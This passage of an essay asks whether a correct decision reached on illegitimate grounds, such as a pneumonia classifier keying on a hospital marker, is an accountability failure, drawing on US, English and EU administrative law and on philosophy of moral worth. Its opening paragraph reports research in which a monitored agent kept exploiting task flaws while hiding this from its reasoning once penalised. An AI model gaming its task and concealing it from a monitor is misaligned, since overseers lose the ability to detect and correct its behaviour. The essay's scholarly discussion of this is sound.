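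None of these rewards checks whether the written steps produced the answer. If a model recognises hospital A's marker and then accurately describes the fluid in the patient's lung, the answer and every step are correct. Both kinds of reward would give the response full marks, and the filter would keep it as a good example.

Training a model on its explanations can make them less reliable. Šekrst cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored an agent's reasoning for signs that it was exploiting flaws in its task. When training penalised the reasoning too heavily, the agent kept exploiting the flaws but stopped revealing this in its reasoning. Counterexamples of the kind Schramowski and colleagues used for image classifiers avoid that problem because they act on the answer instead of the explanation. A developer could show the model the same lungs with different hospital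 markers and reward it only if the diagnosis is correct and stays the same. Again, someone must already suspect the marker.

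## How courts treat a correct decision made on the wrong grounds

Courts dealt with right answers reached for wrong reasons long before classifiers existed. Sometimes an official gives a bad reason for a decision when a better one was available. If someone challenges the decision, the court has to decide whether it stands. This depends a good deal on who made the decision and what kind of decision it was.

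### Judges and agencies

In the late 1930s the Federal Water Service Corporation, an American holding company, was reorganising under a statute that required approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC considered the reorganisation plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares on the open market for about $328,000. Under the fourth plan, these shares would have given them more than 10% of the new company, a stake with a book value of about $1.16 million.

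The SEC found no fraud or concealment and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price for their shares. It still refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. They had to give the shares up for what they had paid, plus 4% interest. The SEC reasoned that the courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade like this.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the US Supreme Court found that the SEC had based an order on a rule that the courts had not established. The SEC's lawyers now offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and the SEC knew from experience how easily they could abuse that position. The Court agreed that the SEC had broad powers to deal with such abuses, but it refused to uphold the order because the SEC had not relied on this argument when it made the order. The Court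 had to judge the SEC by what it did, "not by what it might have done".

Justice Felix Frankfurter explained in his opinion why appeal courts treat lower courts more leniently than they treat agencies. If a lower court reaches the correct result for a wrong reason, the appeal court affirms it. Sending the case back would be wasteful, because the appeal court can supply the right reason and the lower court would only repeat its decision. But an appeal court can't supply a finding of fact that only a jury may make. Frankfurter applied the same logic to agencies. Congress had asked the SEC, not the courts, to judge what was fair to investors, so a court that filled in the missing judgment would be taking over the SEC's job.

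The difference is therefore in who may supply the reason that justifies a decision. Courts are most lenient with legislatures. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a 2007 article in The Yale Law Journal, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds that Congress never stated.

### The same result four years later

Three justices dissented in 1943. Hugo Black thought the SEC's grounds were clear enough, and that the Court was sending the case back only to make the SEC "use more words".

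Black was right about the outcome. The SEC reconsidered the case and refused the managers again, this time relying on the statute and its own experience. It explained that managers who run a reorganisation can influence both its terms and the share price, so buying shares at the same time creates a conflict of interest even if they mean no harm. The US Supreme Court upheld this second order in 1947, in an opinion by Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent. He explained that the Court's first decision had rejected only the SEC's reasons, and that the SEC's mistake gave the managers no right to the profits.

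The managers' victory in 1943 only gained them a delay. But it forced the SEC to commit to a policy on trading by managers and defend it, instead of presenting its order as something the courts had already decided. Murphy's opinion also required agencies to state their grounds clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at them. Both requirements help anyone who deals with the SEC later.

### A banker's ban

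The Supreme Court applied the rule again in 2023, in Calcutt v. FDIC. Harry Calcutt had run a bank in Traverse City, Michigan, that lent more than $38 million to a group of family businesses, which repeatedly defaulted. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, banned him from the industry. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court reverses FDIC disciplinary order against bank exec* (2023) describes the FDIC's mistake. One of the statute's conditions for a ban is that the bank suffered harm or the banker benefited "by reason of" his misconduct. The FDIC's board decided that the misconduct did not have to be the proximate (roughly, direct) cause of the harm. The harms it blamed on him included $6.4 million of losses on other loans to the group.

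The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard his case, ruled that the FDIC had misread the statute. But it upheld the ban by two votes to one because it thought the evidence was enough to support the ban under the correct reading too. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without hearing argument. According to SCOTUSblog's *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp* (2023), the Court held that the Sixth Circuit should have sent the case back to the FDIC instead of reviewing the record itself.

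The Court recognised an exception for cases in which there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency would do, such as when the law requires a particular result. Calcutt's case did not qualify, because the FDIC could choose whether to punish him and how severely. It might have chosen a lighter penalty if it had concluded that he was not directly responsible for most of the losses. Nobody could say whether the ban was correct until the FDIC had made that choice with a proper understanding of the law.

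A ban therefore differs from a diagnosis. The patient at hospital A has pneumonia whatever anyone decides, and any competent radiologist can confirm it from the fluid in her lung. In that respect a diagnosis is more like the lower court's ruling, which someone else can check and support with a better reason. The Chenery rule fits best where an algorithm helps an official exercise discretion, as in deciding whom to inspect or penalise.

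### Is the rule too rigid?

In *Chenery in the Trenches* (2023), a post on the blog Notice & Comment, Nicholas Bagley argues that every federal court of appeals upholds defective decisions when it is confident that the agency would decide the same way again. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs most federal agencies, requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", under which they disregard harmless mistakes. The Supreme Court did not mention this requirement in its Calcutt opinion.

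In *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017), Bagley had made the general case that courts should weigh benefits against drawbacks before they throw out an agency's decision, as they do when deciding whether to exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. He doubts that automatic invalidation improves agencies' behaviour enough to outweigh its drawbacks. *Chenery Unmasked* (2012) also finds the rule too categorical, and argues that judges have reacted by "cheating" on it, which leaves the law more confused than an honest exception would.

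*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* defends the rule, arguing that it makes politically accountable officials adopt the reasons for a decision, so that the agency's lawyers can't invent them later. In the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery*, Ronald Levin defended the rule as a limit on agencies' power.

The critics are most persuasive about small mistakes, because a second hearing does little for anyone when an agency gets a minor fact wrong and everything else supports the same decision. Their argument is weaker in cases like Calcutt's, where the mistake concerned what the FDIC had to prove. Even Bagley concedes that Calcutt's may have been a poor case for an exception.

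### English law

English courts start from a similar position, though they arrive at it differently. A court reviewing a public body's decision does not normally consider whether the decision was a good one. Sales (2025), then a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in his lecture *AI and Public Law* that officials must take into account the right considerations and only those. A decision can be unlawful because the official ignored something the statute made relevant, or relied on something that clearly should not have counted. In the terms used here, an irrelevant operative ground can make a decision unlawful even if a justifying reason exists.

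English judges are also wary of reasons given after a decision. An official who had to give reasons at the time can't ordinarily change or add to them later, particularly if no record from the time supports the new ones. Sales explains that even an honest official may reshape the reasons to meet the legal challenge. The courts are more flexible if the official gave no reasons at the time, and have sometimes accepted an explanation from later letters. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, although a statute or the demands of fairness may create one.

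In 2015, Parliament made it harder for claimants to get relief by adding section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. The High Court must now refuse relief for unlawful conduct if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without that conduct. A judge can depart from this only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

This is nearly the opposite of the American rule, under which courts send a discretionary decision back to the agency if there is the slightest uncertainty about the outcome. English courts can refuse relief despite some uncertainty, so the Sixth Circuit's approach to Calcutt would have looked much more ordinary in England.

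### What would have happened anyway

American courts ask a similar question about public employers. In Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle (1977), an Ohio school board had decided not to renew the contract of Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher. The board cited his call to a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress, and his obscene gestures at students in the cafeteria. The Constitution protected the call but not the gestures.

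The lower courts ordered the board to take him back because the call had played a substantial part in its decision. The Supreme Court objected that, under this rule, a teacher whom the board would have let go anyway could end up better off by making a protected remark than by keeping quiet. The Court therefore divided the burden of proof. The employee has to show that the protected conduct was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer can then avoid liability by proving that it would probably have made the same decision without that conduct.

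The employer has to prove that it would have made the same decision for a good reason, not just that it could have. A board that had known about the gestures for months and had not cared about them could not rely on them afterwards.

Congress set a different rule for workplace discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer breaks the law if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in a decision, even if there were other factors. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the employee can't get damages or the job, but the court can still declare that the employer discriminated and order it to pay the employee's legal fees.

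| Kind of case | What the court must believe about the outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal from a lower court | The result is correct on a ground the appeal court can supply | The decision stands |
| Discretionary order by a US agency | The agency would certainly do the same again | The order can stand |
| English judicial review | It is highly likely that little would have changed | Normally no relief |
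| Mt. Healthy | The employer would probably have decided the same way | No liability |
| US workplace discrimination | The employer would probably have decided the same way | Still unlawful, but no damages or job |

Mt. Healthy does not distinguish whether the employer did wrong from what the employee should get for it, but the 1991 statute does. Under the statute, relying on a forbidden ground is a wrong whatever the outcome, but compensation depends on whether it changed the outcome. English law draws much the same distinction for irrelevant considerations, so under both, a decision can be defective even if a proper one would have left the person no better off.

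A same-decision test is easier to run on a classifier than on a school board. An auditor can remove the hospital's marker from an X-ray and run the program again, but nobody can make the board decide again without its memory of the radio station. The program's answer may still depend on what replaces the removed part of the image, as it did in Schramowski and colleagues' study of beet leaves.

A harder problem is whose decision to compare. If the program relies only on the marker, it has no basis for a diagnosis without the marker, so the defence fails. But the hospital could reply that without the program, a radiologist would have read the X-ray and found the fluid. In Mt. Healthy the same board would have made both decisions, so the case does not help to choose between these comparisons. Using the radiologist's decision would excuse almost any shortcut that happened to give the right answer.

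In practice, the patient at hospital A probably could not bring a successful claim. Most of these rules apply to public bodies or employers, and an ordinary negligence claim requires harm, but she got the right treatment.

### Testing the inputs of an algorithm

Public bodies have begun to use algorithms in decisions that courts review. Sales gives the example of a program that the UK Home Office used to grade visa applications by risk. He suggests that courts should examine whether the responsible official considered four things:

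1. whether the input factors are relevant, with a link to the purpose that somebody can explain and justify
2. how accurately the system performs in actual use
3. how important the factors outside the algorithm are to the decision
4. how uncertain it is that the inputs have a causal connection with what the system predicts.

These are sensible tests, but a shortcut could pass the first two. The input to a pneumonia classifier is a chest X-ray, which is clearly relevant. The marker is part of that image, so a court that examined only the list of inputs would find nothing wrong. The marker rule is also right 85% of the time in actual use at hospitals A and B. The fourth test is more promising if the court applies it to the features the program responds to, not just to the data it receives. To do that, the court would need the kind of evidence that masking or editing an image can provide.

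Sales expects this evidence to be hard to get. Claimants may need the program's code, which the supplier may want to keep secret, and judges may have to hear experts cross-examined, which is rare in judicial review. A claimant normally has at most three months to bring a case, so Sales suggests extending the time limit where appropriate. If there are signs of a systemic fault, he would make the public body explain how its system works, since it has the information.

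He is more accommodating about reasons given after the fact. An automated system often can't give reasons on the spot without losing the speed that made it attractive, so he thinks courts should in principle be more willing to accept later explanations. They should still examine these carefully, especially if the official in charge can't explain the result. Care is particularly important if a language model writes the explanation, since the explanation may leave out what drove the output.

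Sales also worries about the remedy, because a court that finds one automated decision unlawful may discover that the same system has made thousands like it. He suggests orders that give the public body time to correct the system instead of scrapping an expensive program that generally works well. The people affected might then wait a long time for a lawful decision.

### Good paperwork and bad grounds

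American courts strike down agency rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency must consider the relevant factors and must not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that an agency using an algorithm can usually meet this standard on paper by describing how it designed, trained and tested the model, without revealing what the model relies on.

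One of its hypothetical cases concerns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of features are very likely to harm children. Nobody at the FDA can explain why, and past data do not confirm the prediction, but the model has done well in tests, so the FDA requires extra testing for all such drugs. If the law tells the FDA to consider three factors, it can train the model on data about all three, but the model may still put 99.99% of its weight on two of them. The model may also rely on a fourth, prohibited factor that it has inferred from the rest.

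The note's claim that there is no way to know which inputs matter to the model's decision is slightly overstated, since auditors can test the factors they suspect. But the note is right on its main point, that a careful account of how an agency built a model is poor evidence of what the model relies on.

In another case, the Social Security Administration uses a model to approve the strongest disability claims automatically and put the weakest at the back of the queue. The model might come to delay only claimants called Daniel. A human official would realise that something had gone wrong and would know that a manager might ask for an explanation. The note proposes that agencies publish yearly reports on their models' errors and odd results, and that people be able to challenge the decision to keep using a model. This would help with patterns that show up in the results, but a shortcut that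 keeps producing correct answers might appear in the reports only as good performance.

Scholars who are less worried about agencies' use of such models reply that the law has never required courts to "peer into the minds of government administrators". They have a point, since the Chenery rule is about the grounds an agency gives, and courts mostly assume those were its operative grounds. One exception is Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived. The officials in that case had hidden their reasons, whereas officials who use a classifier may sincerely believe their explanation and still be wrong about what drove the result.

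### The right to an explanation

The law on wrong grounds is of little use to people who can't find out what the grounds were. *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023) argues that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents. The paper holds that when an official relies on a prediction nobody can explain, something is lost even if the prediction is accurate, although greater efficiency may outweigh the loss.

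The sociologist Max Weber described modern history as a process of "disenchantment", in which people came to understand more and more of the world. Government by officials who act on expertise and reasons was part of that process. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry that, in the long term, widespread use of inscrutable algorithms would reverse it, so that people would again live under decisions they can't understand. This prediction about how people will experience government is hard to test.

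They exempt algorithms whose answers a person can check independently, such as face recognition, where someone can compare the two faces. That exemption is too broad for algorithms that use shortcuts. A radiologist who confirms the pneumonia shows that the diagnosis is correct, but the program may still have based it on the marker.

European data-protection law is more specific. Williams explains in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. They can also contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Lawyers had long disagreed about how much explanation the right to information required.

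The Court of Justice of the European Union decided Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

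The words "actually applied" bring the right closer to requiring the operative grounds than most of the rules above. A company can't satisfy it with reasons that would have justified the refusal but played no part in it. But a company can only explain what it knows, so a hospital that has never tested its classifier for shortcuts might sincerely answer that the program examines the lungs. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a hospital may owe no such explanation if a doctor makes the diagnosis with the program's help.

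Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, for instance in hiring or credit scoring. They are entitled to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). People probably cannot make much use of Article 86 before then, so the GDPR remains the main source of such a right.

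Article 86 would probably not help the patient at hospital A. It does not cover most diagnostic devices, which the Act regulates separately. It also applies only to people who believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and her diagnosis was correct.

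## Whether a machine can decide for a reason

In Mt. Healthy, the Supreme Court assumed that a school board can let a teacher go for one reason rather than another. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can decide for a reason at all. If it can't, then "right for the wrong reason" is only a figure of speech when applied to a classifier, and any fault must lie with the people who built or used it.

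### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant used the example of a shopkeeper to distinguish doing the right thing from doing it for the right reason. The shopkeeper charges every customer the fair price he owes them, but only because it is good for profits.

Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, thinks that even if self-interest led the shopkeeper to do the right thing extremely reliably, he would deserve no credit for its being right. Kant wrote that when people conform to the moral law from some other motive, their conformity is "only very contingent and precarious", which suggests that the problem is that the shopkeeper will cheat as soon as cheating pays. Singh thinks this reading is misleading. A well-meant act can also be right by accident. In one of Singh's cases, Dora goes to a concert because she wrongly thinks the proceeds will go to charity. Going was still the right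 thing to do, because she had promised a friend she would come, but she had forgotten the promise and kept it only by accident.

Julia Markovits argues in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) that an action has moral worth if and only if the person's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. The shopkeeper who charges fair prices for the sake of profit fails this test because profit is not what makes fair prices right.

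On this account, people don't have to think of what they do as right. *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (Fearnley, 2022) illustrates this with Huckleberry Finn, who lies to slave catchers to protect Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he is doing wrong, but he is responding to Jim's personhood, which is what makes the lie right.

Singh finds the account too generous. Singh considers Jack, a surgeon who cuts a stranger's snake bite to let the venom out. In one version, Jack simply likes draining venom. In another, he likes saving lives in the same way, without seeing anything morally important in it. The second Jack seems to pass Markovits's test, since saving a life is what makes the cut right. Singh denies him credit because the two cases are morally the same from Jack's own point of view, and he is just lucky to like something that matters. Singh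 therefore holds that people deserve credit only if they are moved by moral reasons as moral reasons.

A diagnosis is not usually a moral act, but Markovits's condition is easy to apply to it. The fluid in the patient's lung should both make the diagnosis correct and lead to it. A classifier does not understand why pneumonia matters, so it could never meet Singh's condition. It might meet something like Markovits's, but only if the features that drive its output can count as its reasons.

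### From cause to reason

A feature can cause a model's output without being anybody's reason for it. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why people act from the reasons for which they act. If someone misses a lecture because she overslept, oversleeping explains her absence, but it isn't a reason for which she acted, because she didn't consider it and decide to stay away. If she goes to her doctor because she keeps oversleeping, it is a reason for which she acts, because she thinks it counts in favour of going.

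Sandis divides the reasons why a machine behaves as it does into structuring causes, such as how people programmed it, and triggering causes in its surroundings. For the marker rule, the structuring cause is training on a collection in which most of hospital A's patients had pneumonia, and the triggering cause is the marker on a given X-ray. Knowing both causes doesn't settle whether the marker is a reason for which the classifier gave its answer.

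On the standard view in the philosophy of action, people act for a reason when a belief and a desire cause the action in the right way. Donald Davidson explained the need for "in the right way" with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the other man's fall, but he did not let go for a reason.

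Other philosophers hold that reasons are facts, not states of mind. *Can affordances be reasons* (2023) gives the example of someone who wants a drink and heads for the fridge. Her reason could be her desire for a drink together with her belief that there is one in the fridge or, on the factual view, the fact that there is one there. On the factual view, fluid in a lung can easily count as a reason for a diagnosis, but that doesn't make it the classifier's reason. Similarly, the shopkeeper's duty to his customers was a fact that favoured a fair price, but he ignored it.

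Accounts of acting for a reason usually also require the agent to take the consideration to favour the action. This must involve more than another layer of recognition, because upbringing or habit could condition a person to regard something as a reason just as blindly as to act on it. The main question is whether taking something as a reason requires a mind with attitudes of its own or only the right pattern of responses.

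### The sociopathic soldier

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for reasons, as part of a case against autonomous weapons. One of their arguments is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules a programmer could write down. Another applies even to a weapon that behaves as well as a human soldier.

Purves and his co-authors imagine a sociopath whose country is defending itself against an invasion. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills many enemy soldiers while keeping to the rules that protect civilians. He isn't cruel, but he doesn't see harm to others as a reason against doing something. In a second case, a racist soldier also fights in a just war and keeps to the rules, but he kills out of racial hatred. Purves and his co-authors expect readers to be uneasy about sending either man to war. Since both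 keep to the rules, the unease must come from their reasons. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it cannot treat the value of a life as a reason.

They use an everyday example to show why right conduct is not enough. Two people give Mary flowers, one to cheer her up and the other only to make her boyfriend jealous. The first gift is generous and the second is spiteful, although the flowers are the same. If reasons change what kind of act a gift is, they should matter at least as much when somebody decides who dies. An army may be unable to keep out every sociopath, but deploying autonomous weapons would be like recruiting sociopaths as a matter of policy.

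They argue that a machine can't take anything as a reason because it can't have the attitude this requires, on either of two accounts. For T. M. Scanlon, taking something as a reason is roughly having a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of acting. For Mark Schroeder, the consideration has to strike the agent as salient, so that she finds herself thinking about it.

The weapons they had in mind could not hold a conversation or diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms, but current language models do both. Better performance alone doesn't answer their objection, which concerns attitudes rather than skill. This improvement weakens the argument about rules more, because developers now train models on examples instead of writing the rules down.

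They do not call for an absolute ban. The lack of right reasons always counts against using such a weapon, but other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapon made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In their landmine example, a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons. An ordinary mine avoids this objection only because it doesn't choose at all. They still regard the autonomous mine as an improvement in one respect, because it would spare civilians.

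This concession matters a great deal in medicine. If a classifier caught more pneumonia than radiologists do, the benefit to patients would probably outweigh the objection. The objection is also weaker in medicine to begin with, because a diagnosis is a judgment of fact and not a choice about whom to harm.

In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Garry Young (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons either. He would rather deploy a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. This argument works less well for classifiers. A classifier can't hate anyone, but it can base its output on a patient's race, so its lack of bad motives doesn't prevent it from relying on illegitimate grounds.

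Another objection is that just-war theory traditionally requires right intention of the leaders who take a country to war, not of every soldier, so it may be enough for commanders to have good reasons for using the weapon. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further, contending that the 2015 argument rests on an incoherent assumption. The argument does contain a tension. If the weapon really chooses its targets, it is hard to see why it couldn't choose them for reasons. If it doesn't, the people who deploy it have made the choice, and they can have reasons.

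### Reasons without feelings

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a robot could act for moral reasons even if it had no experiences. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities:

1. noticing the features of a situation that matter morally
2. treating those features as counting for or against an action
3. controlling the decision, so that it would have been different if the reasons had been different.

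Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander, or a slower one that would hurt nobody. He has the first ability if he registers the injury as morally important, and the second if he counts it against the quick route. He has the third if he would take the quick route if the bystander left.

Semler grants that feelings help people with all of this but denies that they are necessary. People can recognise a violation of rights from a description without feeling anything, and they sometimes have to reason against their feelings. Beliefs and desires need not involve any feeling either. There is nothing it feels like to believe that Switzerland is a country, or to want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard. If the argument about rules is right, Semler replies, the problem lies in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

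This is a strong answer to anyone who assumes that reasons require feelings, but it doesn't fully answer Purves and his co-authors. Semler's example of a machine acting for a moral reason is an agent that helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right. Someone who thinks a machine can't have beliefs or wants will reject the example.

Semler's argument also concerns a possible robot, which would need moral concepts and moral understanding. That understanding includes being able to explain a judgment in its own words and apply the explanation to similar cases. An X-ray classifier has at most a thin version of the last of these abilities, because its output would be different if certain features were different, and it has none of the others.

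The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds the practical argument that people will want military robots to interpret blame and respond to it, because the robots will have to tell combatants from non-combatants and will sometimes get it wrong. Training with marked features crudely resembles this. People object to a feature the classifier uses, and the classifier stops relying on it without having to understand the objection.

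### Explaining a program as if it were a person

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli leaves open whether machines literally have beliefs and desires. He relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Tracing the electrons would also work but would take far too long.

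Zerilli argues that people should normally accept the same kind of explanation from machines as from the humans they replace. A council that bans tall buildings may explain that it believes the ban is necessary to protect a recreation area. Nobody expects it to explain what happened in the councillors' brains, which are at least as hard to understand as a neural network. An explanation is often enough to judge a decision if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do with other inputs.

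He imagines a parole program with a few learned rules. One labels offenders "high risk" if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Anyone who knows the rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will be "low risk", and can dispute the rules. Such summaries can be short. One real risk-assessment tool used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from only the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

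Zerilli also discusses a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In intentional terms, it believed that snow indicates a wolf. Snow is not a property of wolves, so this explanation contains everything needed to reject the decision as unjustified. (Zerilli calls this a case of overfitting, but it is better described as a shortcut.)

Zerilli's standard for prediction is too easy to meet if it only means doing much better than chance. Suppose fluid is visible in exactly those patients who have pneumonia. Somebody could then explain the marker rule by claiming that the rule believes fluid means pneumonia. At hospitals A and B, this explanation would correctly predict the rule's output for 85% of patients, while guessing would be right for half. The explanation is brief and predicts well, but it is false. Zerilli also requires that the factors in an explanation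 be the ones that actually produced the output. To check that, an auditor needs X-rays for which the fluid explanation and the marker explanation predict different outputs.

Zerilli assumes that these systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for an X-ray classifier, but a language model's explanation can be misleading even without anything like a motive.

### One patient, two classifiers

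The table compares two idealised classifiers, one that reads only the marker and one that reads only lung tissue, on four versions of the same X-ray.

| Marker | Lungs | Output of the marker classifier | Output of the lung classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fluid | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| B | Fluid | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| A | Clear | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| B | Clear | No pneumonia | No pneumonia |

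Both classifiers give the same correct answer for the patient at hospital A, whose X-ray is in the top row. Their answers differ if either the marker or the lungs are changed. On a functional account, a system's reasons depend on how it responds across cases, so one classifier can be described as responding to the fluid and the other to the marker. If that is enough for having a reason, the lung classifier also meets Markovits's condition, because the fluid that drove its output also makes the diagnosis correct. Neither classifier would meet Semler's fuller requirements. Zerilli can explain both classifiers in terms of beliefs and reject only the belief about the marker.

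This test measures more than reliability. Suppose every patient at A had pneumonia and nobody at B did. The marker classifier would never make a mistake, like a shopkeeper for whom fairness was always profitable. The cases in the two middle rows would never occur in practice, but an auditor could still create them by editing an X-ray. So a functional account is compatible with Singh's point that reliability is not enough, though it can't provide the concern for moral reasons that Singh also requires.

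It is harder to tell what a classifier relied on if it uses both features. Suppose it answers "pneumonia" whenever it detects either A's marker or fluid. For the patient at A, the answer stays the same if only the marker is changed or only the fluid is removed, so neither change by itself shows which features the classifier used.

Fearnley discusses people in a similar position, who have two motives that would each have been enough. She proposes that people deserve praise only if they would also do the right thing for the right reasons in a range of similar situations, chosen for how normal they are rather than how close they are to the actual one. By that standard the mixed classifier does badly, because it calls every healthy patient at A sick, and seeing a healthy patient is a normal situation. Her approach also allows for degrees, which suits real classifiers because they usually rely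 on many features to different extents. But somebody has to decide which situations count as normal, just as somebody has to decide which features are relevant.

Purves and his co-authors would have to say that neither classifier decides for a reason. They can still prefer the one that responds to the lungs. In Sandis's terms, the fluid is a reason why that classifier's output was "pneumonia", even if it is not a reason for which the classifier decided. Likewise, a thermometer that responds to the patient's temperature is better than one that responds to the room's, though nobody thinks that either has reasons. These sceptics can't say that the marker classifier decided badly, so they have to place the fault with people.

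*Machine Intentions* sets out the idea that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's. Taken literally, this gives the wrong result when the program relied on the marker. The developer meant the program to examine the lungs, so its derived reason would be the fluid, which it ignored. It makes more sense to look at what people did and believed.

Suppose a doctor treats the patient at A because the program output "pneumonia" and she believes it examines the lungs. She may have had good grounds for believing that the patient has pneumonia, but her belief is true by luck, like that of someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Singh compares accidentally right actions to beliefs of this kind. The doctor decided for a reason, but that reason depended on a false belief about the program.

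It is not obvious that humans can always be held responsible for what an AI system does, although most discussions of AI ethics take this on faith, according to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025). Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed a non-combatant by mistake, it might be unfair to hold anyone responsible, including the programmer and the commander. Purves and his co-authors mention the reverse problem, a "merit gap", in which a machine does something admirable and there is nobody to praise.

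The correct diagnosis at hospital A is hard to credit to anyone, something like a merit gap, because no person or program worked it out from the patient's lungs. Responsibility for the shortcut is easier to assign, because the developer chose the training data, the hospital chose to use the program, and either could have changed the marker on a few X-rays to see whether the diagnosis changed.

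## Whether a correct decision on illegitimate grounds is an accountability failure

The patient at hospital A had pneumonia and got the right treatment, although the program based her diagnosis on the hospital's marker. Whether anyone failed her depends on what the hospital has to justify. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) treats one party as accountable to another for some conduct if the first must justify that conduct to the second and may face a sanction if the second finds the justification inadequate. The hospital used the program to diagnose her and then treated her for pneumonia. The fluid in her lung justifies the treatment, but not the use of a program that ignored the fluid.

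There are four main answers. One is that a reliable program is enough. Another is that somebody must be able to show why the decision is correct, however the program reached it. Some philosophers hold that the operative grounds must be good too. Finally, the failure may belong to the institution that used the program without finding out what it relied on. Four cases help to compare these views:

- **The marker.** The program correctly diagnoses the patient at hospital A from the marker.
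- **The portable X-ray.** Hospitals everywhere use portable machines for patients too unstable to move. A program recognises portable images and flags the patients as urgent. It works equally well at every hospital, and it flags a man who is indeed in danger.
- **The loan.** A bank's program refuses a woman a loan partly because of her ethnic group, which the law forbids it to use. This feature makes the program more accurate, and she would in fact have defaulted.
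- **The shadow.** A program that examines only the lungs detects a shadow, and its output is "pneumonia". The shadow has another cause, but any radiologist would have made the same mistake.

### Reliability

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it would give true outputs most of the time across an appropriate range of cases, so a good record so far is not enough. Nobody has to know how the algorithm reached a particular output.

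This has obvious appeal in medicine. Suppose one program diagnoses 990 of 1,000 patients correctly on grounds nobody understands, and another diagnoses 800 correctly on excellent grounds. A hospital that chose the second would misdiagnose 190 more people for the sake of better reasons. Doctors also rely on many things they can't explain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain.

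Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanations don't remove the need for trust. If a second program explains a diagnostic program's output, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair point about heatmaps, but an auditor doesn't need a second program to swap the marker on an X-ray and check whether the diagnosis changes.

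Durán treats accuracy as only part of the evidence that a system is reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán argues that this result does not justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because what counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network is not connected to any knowledge of these. Durán therefore looks for three kinds of evidence of reliability: technical performance, a connection with scientific knowledge and expertise, and acceptance by research communities after debate and testing.

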